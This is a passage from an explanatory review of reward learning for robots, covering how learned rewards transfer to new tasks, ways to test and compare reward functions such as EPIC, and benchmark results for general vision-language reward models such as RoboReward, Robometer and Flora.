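McKinney and colleagues suggest that too many of the comparisons came to be between clips of good running. Each run collected comparisons in 50 rounds, so the original policy practised for 20,000 steps between rounds at the lowest setting and 160,000 at the highest. With that much practice, most clips showed the robot already running well. The reward model learned to rank good runs against each other but had few examples of the change from bad running to good, which a new policy has to learn. If this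 explanation is right, researchers should keep collecting comparisons of clumsy behaviour even after the robot has improved.

A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model's scores there were mostly unreliable, and some were far too high. New policies trained on a single reward model sometimes earned almost no true reward. Those trained on the average of five reward models all did at least as well as the original policy, because a large error in one model had less effect on the average. The original policies performed about the same with one model or five, so the difference appeared only after retraining.

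Both environments are simple, and the amount of practice made no clear difference in another small grid. The experiments show that the failure occurs, but not how common it is on real robots.

### Starting from earlier tasks

One way to make transfer easier is to accept that the new task needs some feedback and reduce the amount. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, train a reward model on preferences from earlier tasks so that a few answers can adapt it. They use a meta-learning algorithm called MAML, which looks for starting parameters ψ that minimise

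Σ Lᵢ(ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ))

where Lᵢ is the usual preference loss on earlier task i. The expression in brackets is the model after one small training step on that task, and α is the size of the step. MAML therefore judges a starting point by how well the model predicts preferences after adapting, not before.

On a new task, the robot alternates between practising and collecting answers. After each batch of answers, the software resets the reward model to its initial parameters, ψ, and adapts it to all the answers so far. Continuing from the previous version worked less well. The robot's state and action formats have to stay the same across tasks, but the reward and sometimes the dynamics can change.

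Drawing on ten earlier tasks, the method learned six new ones, such as opening a drawer, with a twentieth of the scripted answers PEBBLE had used. On five of the six, it did as well as training on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers. But PEBBLE had needed about 25,000 answers to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that, about 1,250, may still be more than a person would want to give.

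Hejna and Sadigh also collected answers from real people on four simpler simulated tasks, where about 100 answers or fewer were enough to train a policy. People could skip questions, because many of the pairs chosen for disagreement between reward models looked identical. The pretrained reward helped the robot close a window, a task on which PEBBLE failed completely. It helped less with closing a door, because the earlier tasks had taught the reward model to favour grasping the handle first, when the robot could have closed the door by slamming its arm into it. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning a reward from scratch to work better for a task very different from the earlier ones.

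After policies were moved from simulation to a real arm, the arm's average stopping distance from the target ranged from 6 to 19 centimetres across four goals, compared with 11 to 28 centimetres for PEBBLE. Only the policies were moved, so this doesn't test whether the reward would work on a new robot.

### Using reasons to rule out coincidences

Another approach is to collect feedback that rules out more of the wrong rewards. Suppose every comparison shows a large red cube and a small blue one, and the person always chooses the large cube. These choices fit a preference for red as well as they fit a preference for size. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) collects a short reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger".

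In their method, ReCouPLe, one network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a fixed language model turns the reason into another list, ψ. The software splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = [(φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)] ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The reward is the sum of a reason score and a remainder score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss to fit the reason score to the choice. A stricter version also penalises any difference between the two trajectories' remainder scores. If the remainder score is 2 for the chosen trajectory and 0.5 for the rejected one, the penalty is (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25. This pushes the remainder scores together, so features in the remainder, such as colour, can't account for the choice. Because the language model is fixed, the same reason maps to the same direction on every task.

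Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested this in simulation by swapping the colours of the cubes after training. The reward models had learned two tasks together. During training, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it somewhere.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly, picking | Pairs ranked correctly, placing |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 60% | 82% |
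| Choices, plus a separate loss for the reason | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82% | 94% |

Before the swap, every model was at least 94% accurate on both tasks. The middle row suggests that training has to both give the model the reason and prevent other features from explaining the choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy on picking was still 78%. The stricter version did best here because size was the only reason for every choice. When the reasons varied, a looser version sometimes worked better. It lets the remainders differ but encourages a bigger difference in the reason scores.

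Results on a new task were more modest. After training on three tasks, the reward model ranked 66% of pairs correctly on a fourth, compared with 55% when trained without reasons and 50% for guessing. Scripts supplied all the choices and reasons, whereas a real person may give a vague reason or one that isn't why they made the choice.

### Carrying over the intention

When only the objects change, the robot may be able to treat new objects as if they were old ones. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, keep the learned reward fixed and change the description of the scene before scoring it. Their method has three steps:

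1. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary behaviour, such as the shortest path, and describes the intention behind the difference. From a demonstration of carrying coffee around a laptop, it might infer "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics".
2. In a new scene, the language model decides which objects matter for that intention. It replaces each of these with the training object that had the same role, and marks the others as irrelevant.
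3. The old reward scores the redescribed trajectory. A path over a tablet gets the same score as the same path over a laptop.

The person's intention determines which objects count as similar. If they are packing art supplies, modelling clay can replace a paintbrush but a toothbrush can't, even though the toothbrush is closer to the paintbrush in name and shape.

In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects in total, GIFT picked the better of two trajectories more often than methods that matched objects by appearance or name, and more often than a language model that matched them without first inferring an intention. It improved on the next best method by 7% when carrying a mug or sweeping around a spill, and by 20% when packing a bag or filling a drawer, where several intentions were plausible. On a real arm, GIFT correctly chose to pack the clay and to store a phone among valuables,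 but it chose from a small set of prepared trajectories.

GIFT depends on the language model describing the intention at the right level of generality. If an owner cares only about an expensive laptop, "electronics" is too broad, and the robot would give a cheap radio the same weight in the reward and take needless detours around it. The software can't yet detect uncertainty and request clarification. The experiments also gave it the names of the objects, which a home robot would have to get from its cameras.

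### A procedure for testing transfer

These experiments suggest a more demanding test than checking accuracy on held-out pairs from the same recordings.

1. Hold out whole tasks, along with whole objects, people or robots if the reward has to work with new ones. Splitting one set of recordings at random leaves the same coincidences in both halves. If two features always occur together in training, include tests that separate them, as the colour swap did.
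2. Compare failures with each other and with successes. A reward that ranks every success above a robot that barely moves may still score the wrong drawer almost as highly as the right one. Include clumsy early attempts too, since a new policy will begin with them.
3. Freeze the reward and train several policies from scratch on the held-out task. One policy isn't enough, because McKinney and colleagues sometimes got very different results from repeated runs.
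4. Measure success without using the learned reward. In simulation, the true reward can do this. In a home, people have to judge the results, ideally without knowing which reward produced each policy.

If the new policy fails, researchers should use the learned reward to score both the failed attempt and a known good one. If the good attempt scores lower, the reward is wrong, as it was in the feeding task. If it scores higher, the policy may just need more training or a better algorithm.

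Retraining on a physical arm is slow and can be dangerous if the reward is bad, so the early rounds may have to happen in simulation. But a simulator's dynamics differ from the real arm's, so a reward that works in simulation may not work on the arm.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Gleave and colleagues propose a cheaper check called EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions directly. EPIC first removes any potential shaping, since this doesn't affect the best policy, by replacing each reward with

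C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. Adding potential shaping to R changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so C stays the same. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

distance = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

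The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Changing a reward's scale or zero point does not change the distance.

EPIC can include transitions that are impossible in the training environment but might occur in another, which ordinary tests of a policy can't do. It also doesn't depend on whether a reinforcement learning algorithm works. Its main limitation is that it needs another reward function to compare with the learned one, and a home robot doesn't have the true reward that a benchmark provides. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing models trained in different ways and trusting the largest group that agree, but this fails if those models share an error, as the two reward models in the drawer experiment did.

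The choice of transitions can also reverse the result. Tien and colleagues compared two learned rewards for a feeding task, one learned from perfect answers and the other from noisy answers. On transitions from the training data, the noisy reward was closer to the true one (a distance of 0.136, compared with 0.165). On transitions that the policies reached, it was further away (0.164, compared with 0.130). Only the second comparison matched how well the policies performed, and it required training them first. In one of McKinney and colleagues' grids, EPIC distances grew with longer training even though new policies performed no worse.

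Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret from using the wrong reward, even under new dynamics, but the limit is loose. It is at least 16 / (1 − γ) multiplied by the size of the reward and by the distance. If γ is 0.99 and the reward is always +1 or −1, returns can differ by at most 200, and the limit already reaches 200 at a distance of 0.125. All four distances in the feeding task are larger than that. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC can guarantee low regret relative to the range of possible returns.

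Later work tries to fix these problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward often scores impossible transitions inaccurately, because nothing like them was in its training data, and proposes a distance between reward functions that takes the dynamics into account. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses comparisons where the data covers few of the possible transitions, as is usually the case with recordings from a real robot.

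## Using reward models trained on many robots and tasks

The reward models described so far mostly learned from people's judgements about one task or a few related ones. A general-purpose reward model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the table", and returns a score. Anyone with a new task would only have to write the instruction. Most of these models are vision-language models that researchers have trained further on robot recordings. A survey of this approach by Liang, Lin and colleagues covers 114 methods. Some estimate the chance that the robot has succeeded, and others estimate how much of the task it has completed, which of two attempts is better or how many seconds remain.

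These models still depend on human judgement, though people often gave it for other purposes. Operators demonstrated tasks to train policies, and researchers building reward models count those demonstrations as successes. People testing policies marked attempts as successes or failures, or scored them out of 100. Annotators also checked the labels in some test sets. None of these people is the robot's owner, so the models learn what usually counts as finishing a task but very little about what that owner wants.

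### Scoring video without robot training

The simplest approach uses a model that wasn't trained to give rewards. Some early methods based the reward on how well a camera image matched the text of the instruction. GVL asks a vision-language model how complete the task is in each frame of a video, and shuffles the frames so that the model can't simply give later ones higher scores. TOPReward asks the model whether the robot's trajectory completes the task and uses the probability it assigns to the word "true" as the score. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that such scores aren't calibrated as rewards, so they often need rescaling or a threshold first.

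*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these methods rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task correctly. GVL had a ranking correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect) of 0.19, and TOPReward had 0.13. The underlying models, GPT-5 mini and an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, were fairly small. On a different set of videos, Liang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the frames in order with a fixed prompt, and it scored 0.70.

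RL-VLM-F uses a vision-language model to replace the person who answers preference queries. The model compares pairs of camera images, and a separate reward model learns from its choices. This saves human time, but researchers still have to train a new reward model for every task.

### Turning successes into failures

Public robot recordings are mostly successful demonstrations, so a reward model trained on them sees few failures. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made failures from the successes without recording any new video. They score the final state of each attempt from 1 to 5:

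| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

The researchers chose this five-level scale after an experiment with three simulated tasks. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, whether the scores had five levels or were continuous. Policies trained on a learned success-or-failure score did much worse. The researchers preferred five levels because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale.

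One way to turn a successful video into a failure example is to change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot scores 5 for that task. The same video shows only partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions that would earn scores of 1 to 4. A smaller model wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked them. The other way is to keep the instruction and cut the video off before the robot finishes.

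The training set had 45,072 examples. These included 7,337 from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score each attempt. Lee and colleagues used the examples to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

They then compared 22 models on 2,831 videos whose scores a person had checked. The error is the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, so an error of 1 means the model's scores were off by one level on average. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. RoboReward 4B came fourth at 0.845. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906.

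GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage on this benchmark because it helped create and check the labels. The people who verified the labels also saw the model's reasoning and could only accept or reject each score.

In a further experiment, training the 4B model without the artificial failures raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450. But on the RoboArena videos, where the failures happened naturally, leaving out the artificial ones made little difference (the error was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them). RoboArena supplies over a third of the test videos but only about 4% of the overall score, because the benchmark weights its 23 data sources equally. Lee and colleagues conclude that artificial failures help the model handle more robots and scenes, but the model may also have learned to recognise the kinds of failure that this procedure creates.

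#### Training a real robot with the scores

Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real arm on two tasks. The arm started with a policy trained on a large set of demonstrations and received one reward at the end of each attempt. The table shows its success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
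| A person marking success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the gap between human rewards and RoboReward is five successes on the first task and two on the second. RoboReward clearly made the robot better at both tasks, neither of which was in its training data. The human reward only indicated success or failure, so the experiment doesn't compare RoboReward with more detailed human feedback.

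Gemini sometimes made basic errors. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When the researchers asked it to describe that video, it wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. It gave another attempt 2 out of 5 even though the drawer had opened.

### Comparisons that make use of failed attempts

Progress labels are easy to produce for a successful demonstration. In an eight-frame video, the fourth frame can have a label of 0.5 and the last a label of 1. Failed attempts are harder to label. If a robot carries a mug halfway to the table, drops it and then reaches for it again, someone has to decide how much progress each moment represents. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues avoid this by comparing the failed attempt with a successful one at the same task. They only need to know that the failed attempt was worse.

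Their model, Robometer, is also based on Qwen3-VL. Its training loss has three parts:

loss = progress loss + success loss + comparison loss

The progress loss applies to successful demonstrations and to other attempts that have progress labels. The model assigns a probability to each of ten levels from 0 to 1, and the progress score is the average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities. The success loss trains the model to judge at each frame whether the robot has finished the task. The comparison loss, which is the usual logarithmic penalty, trains the model to predict which of two videos is better.

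The comparisons come from three kinds of pair:

1. A better and a worse attempt at the same task.
2. Videos of different tasks, where the one that matches the instruction is better. The other gets a progress label of 0.
3. A video played forwards and a version in which part of it runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

The third kind comes from an earlier method, ReWiND, which trained a small network to predict progress and used rewound videos as artificial failures. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that these videos can look quite different from real failures. For example, a rewound video of a robot picking up a mug shows the mug returning smoothly to the table rather than being dropped.

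Robometer uses the same network to score progress and compare videos, so training on comparisons that include failed attempts can improve its progress scores, even when those attempts have no progress labels. During training, it reduces every video to eight frames so that the network can't use length as a clue to quality. Robometer processes the two videos in a comparison together, which gave a ranking correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.33 for scoring them separately and applying the Bradley-Terry formula.

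#### A million recordings

The training data contains 1,059,370 recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. About 80% of the recordings are in collections of expert demonstrations. Only about 13% are in collections that mix successes and failures, and most of those come from simulators.

Software produced some of the success labels. In one collection, a vision-language model had labelled the attempts, and the researchers discarded 45% of them after a second model found problems.

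Progress labels also require knowing when the robot finished the task, because operators often keep recording afterwards. The researchers watched ten recordings from each source and marked when the robot finished, which took about two minutes per source. They then applied one cut-off to every recording from that source. Where completion times varied too much for a single cut-off, they used the recordings only in comparisons.

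The table shows what comparisons and failed attempts added. The researchers collected the test videos themselves, in scenes that were not in the training data.

| Training | Ranking of attempts | Gap between successes and failures | Scores rise over time in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

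If there were no ties, a ranking correlation of 0.31 would mean the model ordered about 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 would mean 82%. Comparisons helped even without any real failures, and adding failures helped further.

#### Learning on a real arm

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues then used Robometer to improve an existing policy on a real arm. On a single-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With RoboReward 4B, the success rate reached 55%. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and ended at 20% with RoboReward. Robometer also detected when each stage was complete, so people only had to reset the scene.

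RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. However, its designers trained it to score finished attempts, and this experiment also used it to decide when an attempt was finished. The researchers chose the 4B version because it did slightly better than the 8B version in their ranking test.

RoboReward 8B and Robometer each did better on their own team's benchmark. On RoboReward's benchmark, RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.665, compared with 0.750 for Robometer. On Robometer's ranking test, Robometer scored 0.64 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.47. Robometer still scored 0.55 on the ranking test when trained on RoboReward's data, so both its training method and its larger dataset seem to help.

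### Why a clock would pass the usual test

Researchers often test a reward model by checking whether its scores rise steadily during successful videos. The usual measure is value-order correlation, which compares the scores with the time elapsed. A model that only reported the time elapsed would get a perfect result, even though it would give a failed attempt the same rising scores. In the Robometer experiment, value-order correlation barely changed between the three versions, even though the ranking of attempts improved greatly.

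Liang, Lin and colleagues built a harder test from 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. Annotators marked when the robot met each requirement of the task and when it had a setback, such as knocking over something it had already put in place. The researchers tested 27 models or model versions, none of them their own. The table shows some of the results. Its last two columns give the share of setbacks that the model detected and the share of its detections that were real.

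| Model | Value-order correlation | Ranking of attempts | Setbacks detected | Detections that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| TOPReward | 0.38 | 0.08 | 50% | 11% |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 0.27 | 42% | 17% |
| Flora | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

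No model detected setbacks reliably. RoboReward missed nearly all of them, partly because its five score levels are too coarse to register small changes. TOPReward detected half, but its scores fell so often that most of its detections were false alarms. Drops in GPT-6.1 Sol's score usually marked real setbacks, but it missed three-quarters of all setbacks. When shown two frames at a time instead of the whole sequence, it found more setbacks but also raised more false alarms.

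How well reward models detect a mistake also depends on its type. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf, and five of the nine models in a detailed comparison lowered their scores. Putting an object in the wrong place is harder to detect because the grasp, the movement and the release can all look correct, so the model has to check the destination against the instruction. Even the specialised models that responded best to this mistake missed at least half the cases.

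None of the models could signal that the camera had missed the decisive moment. When a view showed nothing useful about the task, most models that compared pairs of frames still indicated progress.

The models were better at judging whole attempts. The attempt to which GPT-6.1 Sol or Flora gave the highest final score was the most complete one for at least three-quarters of the tasks, compared with less than half for a random choice. The tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random tenth. The evidence is therefore stronger for using these models to select good recordings than for using them to reward every movement.

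### Scoring the movement instead of the scene

A progress score can stay high after a bad movement because the scene still looks nearly finished. For example, a robot might push a mug past its intended place and leave it at the edge of the table. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, score the movement itself. They train a network on successful recordings to predict how the scene should change over the next few frames. The network represents each change as a list of numbers, which has a direction and a size. The reward compares the predicted change with the actual one:

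direction = cosine of the angle between the two changes

size = exp(−|log(predicted size / actual size)|)

reward = direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

If the scene changes in the right direction but only half as much as predicted, the direction score is 1, the size score is 0.5 and the reward is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. A change of the right size in the opposite direction gets a reward of −1. If the robot stays still when it should be moving, the size score is near 0 and the reward is about −0.3. The researchers then rescale these rewards for each task.

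Dream2Reward needs no failed attempts or progress labels. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues report that it separated successes from failures better than progress scores did, reduced reward exploitation and led to better policies, including on a real robot. But the method compares each movement with a single prediction of what success looks like, so a robot that moved more cautiously than the demonstrators, or took a good route they hadn't used, would probably lose reward too.

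### Newer models on the benchmarks

The ranking of 22 models dates from January 2026. In October, *FLORA* presented NVIDIA's reward model, Flora, with newer results on both teams' benchmarks:

| Model | Error on RoboReward's benchmark | Ranking on Robometer's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Flora | 0.400 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | 0.82 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | 0.64 |
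| Robometer | 0.750 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | 0.63 |

The figures for RoboReward and Robometer come from earlier publications, which explains the small difference from Robometer's own table. Flora's lead on the first benchmark comes from partly successful attempts. GPT-6 Astra also beat both older specialised models on both benchmarks, although the researchers who tested it gave it no robot reward training. But newer general models aren't always better, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had larger errors than GPT-5 mini had in January.

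A model with a good ranking score can still miss the moment when something goes wrong. NVIDIA tested this on 40 of its own recordings of two-armed robots, in which people had labelled every half-second as normal, poor or a failure. GPT-6 Astra, the best model at ranking, detected none of the failure moments. Flora detected 53% of them but also labelled about 11% of the normal moments as failures. No other model detected more than 12%. Cost also matters when labelling thousands of hours of video. NVIDIA estimated that Flora's captioning and segmentation models cost $0.72 per hour of video, compared with $88 for GPT-6 Astra.

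Results on unfamiliar robots and scenes are less clear. In *RoboValue* (2026), Robometer had a value-order correlation of 0.87 on new robots and 0.81 in new environments, while RoboReward 8B scored 0.80 and 0.83. These figures show only that the scores still rose with time. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) found that Robometer's success judgements were nearly perfect on one group of simulated tasks but much worse on two others, one involving spatial relations and the other long tasks. The researchers suggest that Robometer did better on the first group because it had trained on similar data. But its training data also included demonstrations of the spatial tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation.

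### Whether the task is done, and how

These models mainly learn whether a robot has done the task. RoboReward's scale is explicitly based only on the final state, so, like a sparse reward, it doesn't depend on the route the mug took. Robometer learns from the whole video, but most of its comparisons are between success and failure, between different tasks, or between forward and rewound video. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues add that Robometer can't measure contact forces or the firmness of a grip, and that they didn't train it to recognise danger. Liang, Lin and colleagues report that Tian, Wu and Bajcsy found a related problem on a real robot, where learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour that human evaluators rejected.

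An owner could put the preference in the instruction: "Bring the coffee without passing over the laptop." But broken requirements were the hardest case in the test by Liang, Lin and colleagues, even when the mistake was as easy to see as an object in the wrong place. A mug's route may be harder to judge because the final image doesn't show it.

Flora also accepts a scoring guide, in which the user lists the steps of the task and the points for each, up to a total of 1. An owner might give 0.5 for delivering the mug, 0.3 for avoiding the laptop and 0.2 for not spilling anything. A robot that carried the mug over the laptop but delivered it without spilling would score 0.7. On 40 recordings that people had graded with such guides, Flora's error was 0.065, compared with 0.036 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.326 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The guides were lists of task steps, so these results are better evidence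 of how well the models grade partial completion than of how well they judge whether a robot acted as someone wanted.

Flora's half-second labels cover hesitant and clumsy movements, but they reflect NVIDIA's guidelines for annotators. Freeform Preference Learning instead trained on people's separate judgements of qualities such as speed and hygiene, so an operator could choose between those qualities.

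A general model might also be a good starting point for learning what a particular owner wants. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer further on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. Its ranking correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.79, although they adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The original Qwen3-VL, trained the same way on the same recordings, reached only 0.07. The recordings weren't about any particular person's preferences, so it is still unclear how many answers Robometer would need to learn that an owner wants the mug kept away from the laptop.
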